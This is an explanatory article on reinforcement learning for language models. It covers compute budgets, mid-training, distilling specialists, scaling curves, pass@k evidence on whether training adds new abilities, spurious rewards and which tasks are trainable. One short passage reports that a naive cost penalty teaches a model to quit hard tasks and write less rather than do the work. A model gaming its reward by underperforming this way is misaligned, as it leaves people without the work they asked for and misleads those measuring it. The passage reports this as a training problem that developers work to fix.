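Inkling 2 Small has the highest ratio mainly because its pretraining was so short. Its reinforcement learning run, which took nine days on 2,048 GPUs, used only about a sixteenth as many GPU-hours as Beam's. The developer, Thinking Machines Lab, reported that pretraining took under three days but not how many GPUs it used, so Lambert estimated about 1,500. If pretraining also used 2,048, the ratio drops to about 3. In *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab attributes the model's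 gains to improvements at every stage, including more efficient pretraining and "a large, unified RL run".

A high ratio doesn't make a model one of the best. Marshall notes that Beam trails the top Chinese models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of agents working on a command line. Inkling 2 Small scored below DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash on four of the five coding and research tests for which Thinking Machines Lab lists both models.

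### Why GPU-hours overstate the arithmetic

A GPU-hour measures how long a chip was occupied, regardless of how much arithmetic it did. In pretraining, the text already exists, so a GPU can process thousands of tokens at once. In reinforcement learning, the model first has to write its attempts one token at a time. The GPU fetches the weights from memory at each step and spends much of its time waiting for them. Attempts also differ in length, so some GPUs sit idle until the slowest attempts finish. Kourabi and Patel describe a partial remedy, updating the weights while long attempts are still running, which can double the number of updates in a given time.

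In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume that GPUs reach 15–35% of their peak arithmetic rate in pretraining and 5–20% in reinforcement learning. Their appendix uses 1–10% for reinforcement learning. At the midpoints of these ranges, an hour of reinforcement learning does half as much arithmetic as an hour of pretraining, or less than a quarter as much with the appendix's figures. Beam's ratio of 1.7 then falls to about 0.9 or 0.4, and Inkling 2 Small's ratio of 4 falls to about 2 or 0.9. These results are only a rough guide because Denain and Wu chose the ranges for Chinese companies using older chips.

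Beam's token counts allow another check. Pretraining takes about six operations per active parameter for each token. Reinforcement learning takes about eight: two to write the token and six to learn from it. Beam's pretraining covered 23.8 trillion tokens, so reinforcement learning would have needed about 17.9 trillion to match it in arithmetic, or nearly 180,000 tokens for each of 100 million attempts. Long software tasks can reach that length, but it seems high for an average. (The calculation ignores the extra work of attending to long contexts, which would lower the figure.)

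Reinforcement learning therefore clearly took more GPU time than pretraining for these two models, but it is doubtful that it did more arithmetic for Beam. A company choosing how to use its chips cares mostly about GPU time, because a GPU hour costs the same for either kind of training.

### Shares of all compute at Anthropic and OpenAI

SemiAnalysis has also estimated how Anthropic and OpenAI divide their combined compute, in figures Lambert relays from the news site OfficeChai. By this estimate, pretraining's share fell from 67% in early 2024 to 7% in late 2026, while the share for post-training, including reinforcement learning, rose from 5% to 55%. The rest includes serving customers.

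The figures for later quarters are projections, and combining the two companies hides any difference between them. Pretraining's share of compute can also fall without the amount of pretraining falling. If the companies' total compute grew to about 9.6 times its starting level, 7% of the new total would equal about 67% of the old one.

The 55% and 7% figures also don't mean that a typical model gets eight times as much post-training as pretraining. Companies can post-train the same base model many times, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, and they run many experiments that never become products. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs for released models accounted for only 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024. The figure was 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies.

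### Mid-training

In 2026, many developers put another stage, called mid-training, between pretraining and reinforcement learning. The model still predicts the next token, but on more carefully chosen text. Kourabi and Patel say mid-training is used to update the model's knowledge, deepen it in particular subjects, and prepare the model for heavy reinforcement learning. According to Lambert, the text includes written-out reasoning, so the model starts learning to reason step by step before it receives any reward.

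This preparation matters because a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a problem it never solves. If mid-training raises the pass rate on hard problems from zero to a few per cent, the model can start learning from them through reinforcement learning. Microsoft AI (2026) emphasised science, mathematics and coding in the mid-training of its MAI-Thinking-1 model to give reinforcement learning a strong foundation. Reflection mid-trained Beam in two stages on data whose correctness it could verify.

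Mid-training can also be large. Kourabi and Patel report that Meta used 1 trillion tokens for a coding model, and they expect OpenAI to use five to ten times as many. The low end of that estimate, 5 trillion tokens, is a fifth of the number used in Beam's pretraining. OpenAI's 18 months of progress from one base model may therefore be due in good part to further text prediction as well as reinforcement learning.

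Developers also add attempts from earlier reinforcement learning runs to the mid-training text, and this passes skills from one model to the next. Lambert doubts whether a true base model, one with almost no trained reasoning, still exists, even inside the companies.

### Training specialists and merging them

After mid-training, a developer can make several copies of the model and train each one for a different kind of work. While the copies are separate, training one can't damage the skills of another. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) describes the general method, in which each copy gets its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and the developer then merges their abilities into one model of the same size. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve of these specialized copies, covering fields such as mathematics, search, coding and safety.

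The usual way to merge them is multi-teacher on-policy distillation, which Xiaomi introduced in *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026). Distillation means training one model, the student, to reproduce the behaviour of another, the teacher. "On-policy" means that the student learns from its own attempts. Lambert lists DeepSeek V4, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and the latest GPT models among those that use the method. It works like this:

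1. The student, a general model, attempts tasks from every specialist's field.
2. The training program sends each attempt to the specialist for that field.
3. The specialist reads the attempt and calculates the probability it would have given to each token.
4. An update makes a token more likely if the specialist gave it a higher probability than the student did, and less likely if it gave it a lower one.

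In a simple version, the signal for the token at position t is

s_t = log π_teacher(y_t | x, y_<t) − log π_student(y_t | x, y_<t)

where y_<t is everything in the attempt before that token. If the teacher gives a token 60% and the student gives it 20%, the signal is log 3 = +1.10. If the teacher gives it 5% and the student 50%, the signal is log 0.1 = −2.30.

Distillation thus scores each token separately, which GRPO does not, and it doesn't need a group of attempts to compare. *Motif 3* (2026) describes using distillation to merge seven specialists, six of them trained with GRPO. The merging used a single attempt per prompt and no rewards from the environments.

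DeepSeek's earlier method fine-tuned a model on another model's finished solutions. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* explains why that works less well across many fields. A student trained only on its teachers' text isn't taught what to do after its own mistakes, and small errors accumulate. On-policy distillation can use the teacher to train the student to continue from those mistakes.

Running twelve teachers doesn't take twelve times as much compute as running one, because each attempt goes to only one teacher. But twelve models of 250 billion parameters don't fit in GPU memory together, so the Solar team kept one there at a time and stored the others in ordinary memory. *Branch and Consolidate* notes that a teacher's guidance is harder for the student to use when the two models have drifted far apart and give high probability to different next tokens.

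Practice still varies. Reflection merged two specialists to make Beam, while Thinking Machines Lab used one combined run for Inkling 2 Small.

### Gains on top of an already trained model

Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters, had already been through extensive reinforcement learning for coding when Cognition, which makes coding agents, trained it further. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) gives the results before and after:

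| Test | Kimi K3 | SWE-2 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 44.2% | 50.0% | 5.8 points |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 68.5% | 73.0% | 4.5 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 21.5% | 27.3% | 5.8 points |

So the earlier training had not exhausted the method. Some of the gain probably came from better tasks and graders, since Cognition tripled its number of environments and used earlier versions of SWE-2 to find weaknesses in its graders. More training did not make up for every difference between models. On Terminal-Bench 4, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 57.9%, more than twice SWE-2's score.

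Cognition also trained the model to be economical. It used the score

R = S − λC

where S is 1 for success and 0 for failure, C is the cost of the attempt, and λ sets how heavily cost counts. Each effort level that a user can choose has its own λ. If the model has pass rate p, trying earns p − λC on average, while giving up at once earns about 0. Trying therefore pays only when p is greater than λC, and on hard tasks a careless penalty teaches the model to quit.

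Reflection's technology chief, Ioannis Antonoglou, described this problem to Marshall. He said a model under a naive penalty on tokens "will just learn to not solve the task", because writing less is easier than doing the work. Reflection addressed this with a very large amount of reinforcement learning. In the formula, more training raises p until attempting the task is worthwhile.

### How returns grow with compute

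Khatri and colleagues looked for a rule that would make the returns on reinforcement learning as predictable as those on pretraining, in a study that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They found that the pass rate follows a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, when plotted against the logarithm of compute:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R(C) is the pass rate after training with compute C, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Reaching 90% of the possible gain takes 9^(1/B) times C_mid, which is nine times C_mid when B = 1 and three times when B = 2.

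To test the formula, Khatri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems for 100,000 GPU-hours. Every 100 steps they measured its pass rate on 1,000 problems they had held back from training, with 16 attempts at each. They fitted the formula to the results from the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and it closely predicted the rest. They did the same with a larger model, predicting its results at 45,000 GPU-hours from the first 16,000.

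The formula helps developers choose between training methods. A method can lead early and still have a lower ceiling, so developers who compare methods only on short runs can pick the wrong one. Many popular adjustments changed only how quickly the model approached the ceiling. Dividing by the standard deviation, the step that separates GRPO from Dr. GRPO, made little difference. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer had a much larger effect, raising the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. It addressed a small mismatch between the token probabilities calculated by the software that generates attempts and those calculated by the software that updates the weights.

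This curve is much more encouraging than the one Gao and colleagues found for learned reward models, because with a fixed check quality rises towards a ceiling instead of peaking and then falling. But the ceiling applies only to a given model and set of training problems, and the test run used a seventieth as many GPU-hours as Beam's.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the sigmoid with a simpler rule, in which each doubling of compute adds the same number of points, with no ceiling. Both fitted the training data almost perfectly, because the sigmoid flattens only late in training, at a point most runs don't reach. Forecasts were reliable up to about twice the compute in mathematics but varied more in coding and planning. A developer can therefore predict the gain from the next doubling fairly well without knowing how far away the ceiling is. Reflection saw no plateau in Beam's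 results, which is consistent with either rule.

### Toby Ord's objection

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning gives poor returns on compute. According to Epoch AI's reply, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), his main evidence is the pair of charts that OpenAI published with o1. By Ord's reading, 100 times as much thinking raised o1's accuracy on AIME from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Accuracy rose roughly half as fast with training, so matching the gain from 100 times more thinking would take about 100 × 100 = 10,000 times more training. (Without rounding the ratio to one half, the result is about 4,300.) Ord found broadly similar results comparing o1 with o3, and o3 with GPT-5.

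Ord argues that reinforcement learning yields little information per hour of training. He also thinks its main benefit is teaching models to make good use of longer outputs, which cost money every time a model is used. If he is right, extra compute will drive less AI progress than it did in the pretraining era, and the best results will stay expensive.

Epoch AI agrees that longer outputs account for much of the benefit, and that more thinking is often cheaper for tasks a model can already solve that way. But it points out that reinforcement learning also lets models solve some tasks that no amount of thinking would have solved before, which a comparison of slopes on a single exam doesn't capture.

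It also disputes the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI's charts had few points and no numbers on their compute axes. Better methods can also change the slope. In tests by Khatri and colleagues, their recipe improved more than twice as fast as GRPO, though at much smaller scales than o1. OpenAI also had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was a small part of the budget.

Epoch AI estimates that the price of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. In April 2025, an OpenAI model used 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics. That December, a different OpenAI model used 5 million. The newer model's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell about threefold. Epoch AI adds that cheaper models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in general use, so the real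 fall in price may be smaller.

Epoch AI has the better case on cost and on the weakness of the 10,000-fold estimate, but a version of Ord's wider worry about compute still holds. Until 2025, a company could multiply its reinforcement learning by 10 with a small addition to its total budget. If post-training already takes 55% of compute, giving it all the company's compute would multiply it by only 1.8. After that, post-training can grow only as fast as the company's total compute.

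### What pretraining still contributes

In September 2025, Epoch AI expected this limit. It predicted that OpenAI would return to larger training budgets and that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. Kourabi and Patel likewise warn against dismissing pretraining. Anthropic, xAI and especially Google made significant gains by scaling it up while OpenAI was relying on an old base model.

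Reinforcement learning also achieves more when it starts from a better model. Khatri and colleagues' larger model used only some of its 16 expert components for each token. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, it surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute, and increasing model size helped more than longer attempts or larger batches. Because the two kinds of training work together, comparing their shares of compute can't show how much each contributed to a model's ability.

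Perplexity, a measure used in pretraining, shows how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that gives every actual next token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. When OpenAI's leaders suggested using perplexity to set limits on AI capability, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. He also argued that such limits would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. A model can become much better at finishing a software project without getting any better at predicting ordinary text.

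## Since April 2025: what the training adds and how far it carries over

A higher score after reinforcement learning can mean that the model can solve more problems, that it solves the same problems more efficiently, or that it only looks better because the measurement changed (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data*). The difference affects how widely developers can apply the method. If reinforcement learning only makes existing abilities reliable, developers have to supply every ability through earlier training. If the gains stay close to the practice tasks, every new kind of work needs its own tasks and graders.

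### Counting the problems a model can ever solve

To separate new abilities from better reliability, researchers use pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the model has pass rate p on a problem and its attempts are independent, then for that problem

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The score for a whole test is the average over its problems, and pass@1 is ordinary accuracy.

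Suppose a test has two problems and the base model solves each 2% of the time. Training then raises the pass rate to 90% on the first problem but lowers it to zero on the second.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 2% | 99.4% |
| Trained | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is far better on a single attempt. With 256 attempts, the base model almost always solves both problems and the trained model solves only one.

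Researchers don't know p, so they collect n attempts, count the c correct ones, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked from the n are all wrong. With 2 correct attempts out of 10, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%.

### The base model catches up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, April 2025) used this measure to compare models before and after training on checked answers in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The mathematics models were an 8-billion-parameter Llama and several Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Both versions of each model got the same prompt and up to 1,024 attempts per problem.

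The trained models scored higher when k was small, but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts. On the 30 AIME problems from 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once, and the trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

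Yue and colleagues also ran GRPO themselves on 2,000 competition problems, starting from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, and tested the model on new problems from the same collection:

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

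They concluded that training added no new solutions and only raised the probability of ones the base model could already write. They also found that the trained model's solutions had low perplexity under the base model, meaning the base model could easily have written them, but this check covered only two problems.

They argue that a language model could write so many different texts that, during training, it finds rewarded solutions only among those pretraining has made reasonably likely. Training therefore keeps reinforcing solutions the model could already produce. Distillation doesn't have this limit, because a teacher model supplies the solutions. A Qwen model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's solutions solved more problems than its base model, however many attempts per problem they tested.

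### Lucky guesses

Pass@k counts a problem as solved even if the reasoning was wrong and the answer was lucky. AIME answers range from 0 to 999, so a program that picked whole numbers at random would have a 64% chance of hitting the right one at least once in 1,024 tries. Other tests are easier to guess. According to *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026), always answering "2" scores 2.69% on 7,500 MATH problems, and drawing from the ten most common answers reaches 20.6%. (The second figure must allow repeated guesses, since a single draw from ten answers can't be right more than 10% of the time on average.)

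Guessing helps a base model more because its answers vary more. A trained model tends to repeat one answer, so extra attempts add few new guesses.

Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses in several ways. When they removed the AIME problems that the base model could occasionally answer without reasoning, the curves for the remaining 18 looked much the same. They also read the solutions to the hardest problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one sound solution for 5 of the 6 problems they could judge, and the trained model for 4 of 6. The base model also caught up in programming, where a wrong program almost never passes a full set of tests by luck. Guessing therefore inflates the mathematics scores but doesn't explain the whole result.

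### Longer training and more attempts

A run of 450 steps is short compared with R1-Zero's 10,400. Nvidia's ProRL project (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for thousands of steps on mathematics, code, science, instruction following and logic puzzles. Its developers argued that the base model catches up with the trained model only in fields that its earlier training covered well, and that reinforcement learning can expand a model's reasoning in other fields.

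In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), some of them also at Nvidia, tested this separately for each question, with up to 16,384 attempts on some puzzles. They counted a question as gained if only the trained model solved it, and as lost if only the starting model did.

| Trained model | Parameters | Gained | Lost | Solved by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL v2 | 1.5 billion | 48 | 175 | 2,388 |
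| Skywork-OR1 | 7 billion | 26 | 86 | 2,685 |
| Nemotron | 7 billion | 28 | 56 | 2,715 |
| Nemotron | 14 billion | 8 | 23 | 2,418 |
| Phi-4 Reasoning Plus | 14 billion | 16 | 23 | 2,474 |

Every model lost more questions than it gained. Luck can make a rarely solved question count as gained or lost, but it should do each about equally often, so it can't explain the imbalance. The 14-billion-parameter models lost less than 1% of the questions their starting models could solve.

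ProRL's developers were partly right. Of the 48 questions their model gained, 39 were outside mathematics, and on three kinds of puzzle it stayed ahead of the base model at the largest number of attempts shown. But it lost 113 questions outside mathematics. The result on hard graph-colouring puzzles was more typical. ProRL raised single-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96%, but with 2,048 attempts per puzzle, both it and the base model solved them all.

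Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, explain why pass@k falls at large k even when a model learns something new. If a model solves a problem once in 8 attempts, its pass rate is probably around 1 in 8, and its chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts is already almost 1. More training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it keeps concentrating probability on the model's most common solutions, and rarer ones disappear. In their experiment, the model went through the same training problems 20 times. Between the fifth and twentieth rounds, average accuracy on two hard tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

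Chen and colleagues also followed problems the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable, so the total fell. They then gave most of the training weight to problems with few or no successes. This raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from the base model's 53.3% to 63.3%, whereas ordinary GRPO lowered it to 46.7%. The gain over the base model is only three problems out of 30, and on two other hard tests the method matched the base model or beat it by 0.2 points. Accuracy on a single attempt was also slightly lower than with GRPO.

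Making more attempts at each problem is another remedy. In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) took the ProRL model, which had stopped improving after about 3,000 steps with 16 attempts per problem, and raised the number to 512, after which it started improving again. Probabilities add up to 1, so when training makes one correct solution more likely, it can make another correct solution less likely if that solution didn't appear among the attempts. A solution with a 1% chance of appearing in each attempt is absent from 85% of groups of 16 attempts, but from only 0.6% of groups of 512.

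*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that early training narrows what a model can solve and that prolonged training expands it. The runs described above showed the opposite pattern. Chen and colleagues found that most gains in solvable problems came early in training and that losses built up later. Wu and colleagues found that coverage of AIME 2025 and Minerva rose partway through training but ended below where it started. Training for more steps therefore does not seem to be enough on its own to expand what a model can solve.

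Reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its base, since some previously unsolvable problems do become solvable. But for the models in these tests, there is good evidence that the usual recipes mostly make existing abilities reliable. None of these models had more than 32 billion parameters, while Beam has 501 billion.

Studies of which errors training removes support the same conclusion. *Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving* (2025) reports that GRPO reduced a small model's slips in basic arithmetic and logic but not its errors in high-school mathematics. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed a model's outputs without reshaping its internal representations of arithmetic errors.

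Reliability still matters a great deal. A model that succeeds once in 256 attempts is useful only if something can pick out the successful one. Reliability also compounds over long tasks. If a job takes 50 steps and any mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes the job 0.5% of the time. At 99% per step, it finishes 61% of the time, which would look like a new ability to a user.

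### Combining skills

A model might also gain new abilities by combining skills it already has. *OMEGA* (2025) describes training models on separate mathematical skills and then testing them on problems that needed two of those skills. The models often scored above 69% on each skill alone, but in almost all cases they failed when a problem required both. On problems that needed a new kind of strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings.

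Yuan and colleagues concluded, more hopefully, that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine basic skills it already has. *Select and Improve* (2026) notes the conflict and reports a condition that may explain it. In its experiment, a model had to solve a chain of algebra problems, using each answer in the next problem. Reinforcement learning greatly improved results on chains of three to five problems for a version of the model that had seen some two-problem chains during fine-tuning. The same training didn't help at all for a version that could solve each problem but had never seen a chain.

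The likely reason is that the second version almost never completed a chain, so training had few successes to reinforce. If so, models that occasionally combine skills by chance would give the more hopeful result.

Training on combined tasks may work better than training on each skill separately. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improved the individual skills, while training on individual skills carried over less well to combinations. An AI agent that learns to search a database and to update a calendar separately may not learn to use the search result to decide what goes in the calendar.

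### What earlier training has to supply

Researchers usually don't know exactly what a commercial model saw in pretraining, so they can't tell whether an ability is new. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), from Carnegie Mellon University, avoids this problem by using artificial reasoning tasks and fully controlling the training text. After reinforcement learning, models reliably applied a skill in a new context only if pretraining had included at least a little of that context. With the same total compute, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on hard, unfamiliar problems.

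A model's accuracy before reinforcement learning can be a poor guide to how much it will improve. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of OLMo 2, an open model, saved at different points in its pretraining and mid-training. Two of these copies each scored 3.5% on a set of newly generated arithmetic problems. After the same reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers, the best run from one copy reached 8.5% and the best run from the other 55%.

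### Rewards that carry no information

Surprising evidence about earlier training comes from rewarding models for the wrong things. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and replaced the usual check with progressively worse ones. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
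|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The most common answer among the original model's 64 attempts | 27.1 points |
| A chosen wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| A coin flip | 21.4 points |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 points |

Rewarding answers by coin flip produced almost three quarters of the gain that came from rewarding correct answers, even though a coin flip gives no information about mathematics. Llama and OLMo models trained the same way mostly did not improve or got worse when rewarded at random or for wrong answers.

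Shao and colleagues traced part of the effect to the Qwen model's habit of reasoning in Python code, which it couldn't run. It wrote code in 65% of its answers, and those were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with bad rewards raised the share of answers with code to about 90% or more. But if accuracy within each group stayed the same, writing code every time would raise the score only to 60.9%, a gain of 11.5 points. So the habit explains at most about half of the coin-flip gain.

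A revised version of the paper attributes the strengthening of such habits to GRPO's clipping. Random rewards push a behaviour up as often as down, so the pushes should cancel out. Clipping can upset this balance and tends to make common behaviour more common, because its limit is proportional to a token's old probability. With a limit of 20%, a token with a 10% probability can rise only to 12%, while one with a 90% probability can rise to 100%.

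Others suspect that the model had memorised the test. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the dispute, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, while Llama 3.1 8B could complete only 3.8%. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that when the same Qwen model was trained on newly generated calculations, correct rewards worked well and random ones gave at most small, unstable gains. Shao and colleagues' own results on AIME 2025, a test newer than the model, also fit this explanation. Rewarding correct answers was clearly better on that test, and the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

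Memorisation can't be the whole explanation either. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that bad rewards also helped a Llama model on two kinds of logic task. Mao and colleagues got large gains from random rewards on arithmetic problems they had generated themselves, but only with copies of OLMo 2 from mid-training. They trained two copies, one from the end of pretraining and one from early mid-training, on the same attempts with the same random rewards. When the later copy had written the attempts, it improved by an average of 13.7 points and the earlier copy by 2.9.

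In another test, they replaced every question with random tokens, leaving only an instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. With random rewards, the best of 32 runs raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they also removed the instruction, accuracy never rose above 23%. The model had no mathematics to practise on, so it must already have had the skill, and training made it use the skill more often. However, results with random rewards vary widely from run to run, so the best run is weak evidence of how a typical run would perform.

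These findings are a reason for caution about research that uses only Qwen models, because a new reward can raise Qwen's score without teaching it anything. Many academic groups used only Qwen in 2025 because the models were open and good at mathematics. Chen and colleagues' main results also come from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so they need to be repeated on other models. Yue and colleagues' results are better supported because their base models caught up in the Llama family too.

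### The bet on transfer

Even if reinforcement learning mostly improves reliability, its benefits could still spread widely if practice in one field helped in others. In 2025, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner asked in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026* where else developers could grade hard problems automatically, and how much improvement in those areas would carry over to other work.

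She thought some skills were already clearly carrying over to other work. Models trained on mathematics and code had learned to notice mistakes, go back and try again, and break problems into parts, which should help with almost any task. But the companies published too little to show how far this went. For example, OpenAI said it had trained its Deep Research tool on browsing tasks, and the tool did well at web research. Outsiders couldn't tell whether reaching that level took a lot of new training or only a little on top of skills from mathematics and code.

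Toner guessed that automatic grading would work for only a small part of what people want AI to do, but that models would then need only small, hand-made sets of examples to do very well in many other fields. She was unsure how broad each set could be. One set might cover every part of managing an online business, or developers might need a separate set just for booking flights.

According to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, AI companies were betting by 2026 that training on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of environments would produce general problem-solving skills, such as the ability to make progress on an open-ended project for weeks despite errors and ambiguity. A model with those skills could learn an unfamiliar job from the information in front of it, without further changes to its weights.

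### How far the gains carry

Within mathematics, early gains carry over to new problems much better than later ones. In the GRPO run by Yue and colleagues, the first 150 steps raised accuracy by 16.2 points on the training problems and 14.9 points on new problems from the same collection. The next 300 steps added 16.4 points on the training problems but only 3.2 on the new ones. On MATH-500, a different and easier set, accuracy rose by 39.9 points in the first 150 steps and 1.9 in the next 300. Some of that 39.9-point gain may not come from learning mathematics, since training with random rewards raised a Qwen model's score on the same test by 21 points.

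DeepSeek-R1's training gives a rough idea of how far gains in one field carry over to others. The stage that rewarded checked answers added 15 points on AIME, a mathematics test, but only 5.7 points on AlpacaEval's open-ended requests, and it hardly changed how well the model followed formatting instructions.

Dwarkesh doubts that skills carry over from short tasks to long ones. He cites an interview in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that a model may do worse when users give it longer contexts than it saw in training. Dwarkesh asks how practice at office work would prepare a model to build a company if short practice doesn't prepare it for long tasks. He admits he may be reading too much into the remark, and he probably is, because Amodei was talking about how much text a model can handle. A model could struggle with long text for reasons unrelated to planning or persistence.

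The experiments on combining skills support Dwarkesh's worry better. In *OMEGA* and *Select and Improve*, models that had mastered each part of a task still failed at the whole. But a few two-part examples were enough for reinforcement learning to work on chains of up to five parts, so models can overcome this failure once they have some experience of combining parts. A model that makes fewer mistakes at each step is also more likely to complete a long task, even if it learns nothing new about planning. No one has shown that either effect extends from a five-part algebra problem to running a business, and Dwarkesh himself calls the question open.

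Toner's more modest guess fits the evidence better than the companies' bet. Reinforcement learning carries over well to similar problems. It can also carry over to a new context if the model has had a little earlier exposure to that context. It helps much less with combinations the model has never seen, and hardly at all with problems that need a new strategy. A developer who wants a model to do a new kind of work will therefore probably need at least some practice tasks from that work.

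## Since mid-2025: what makes a task trainable

If each new kind of work needs at least some practice tasks of its own, progress depends on which kinds of work developers can turn into practice tasks. From July 2025, several writers tried to predict which kinds those would be. They started with how easily someone can check the result, then added other conditions as that criterion alone proved too simple.

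### Tasks that are easier to check than to do

In July 2025, the AI researcher Jason Wei pointed out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but only moments to check. Other tasks, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, take about as long to check as to do, because checking the sum means adding the numbers again. And some are harder to check than to do. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it was good for people would take years.

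Wei's rule, which he calls verifier's law, is that AI becomes easier to train on a task in proportion to how easily someone can check the results. He lists five properties that make a task verifiable:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes seconds.
3. Many solutions can go through the check at once.
4. The check closely tracks the real quality of the solution.
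5. The check can rank solutions, as well as separating right from wrong.

DeepSeek's R1-Zero shows why speed and scale matter. Its training needed about 5.3 million scores. Human graders taking ten minutes per score would have needed about 880,000 hours, or about 440 working years. The fourth property guards against the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues found with reward models. The fifth helps when a model never fully succeeds. If eight attempts all fail but pass different numbers of tests, a score based on the number passed still shows which attempts were better.

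Wei's best example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that repeatedly proposes solutions and measures them. One of its problems was to find the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of side 1. The problem has all five properties. The system also didn't need to get better at other problems, because the only aim was to solve this one. Wei predicted that AI would solve every solvable problem of this kind within the next few years.

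His broader evidence is weaker. He notes that most AI benchmarks have been easy to check and that AI has solved most of them. But he says that a benchmark lacking the first four properties would struggle to become popular. Well-known benchmarks therefore include few hard-to-check tasks and can't show whether AI improves more slowly on them.

### Whether a model can practise

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, reached a similar rule in November 2025 by comparing AI with earlier computing. Around 1980, the best guide to whether a computer could take over a task was whether someone could write down the steps, as with bookkeeping. Developers can now specify a goal and let training find a neural network that meets it. According to Karpathy, in *Verifiability*, the best guide is therefore how far an AI can practise the task. He gives three conditions for the environment:

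- It is resettable, so the model can start a new attempt.
- It is efficient, so the model can make many attempts.
- It is rewardable, so an automated process can score each attempt.

Only the third of Karpathy's conditions is about checking solutions, which is all Wei's properties cover. The others are about whether the model can produce enough solutions to check. This hardly matters for a mathematics problem, because starting again only means sending the model the same text. It matters much more when an attempt sends an email or spends money.

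Karpathy expects AI to improve more slowly at tasks that don't meet these conditions, relying on imitation or on skills that happen to carry over from other training. His examples are creative work, strategy, and tasks that combine real-world knowledge with context and common sense.

### How little each score teaches

A model needs many attempts because each score contains little information. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Toby Ord estimated the amount in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

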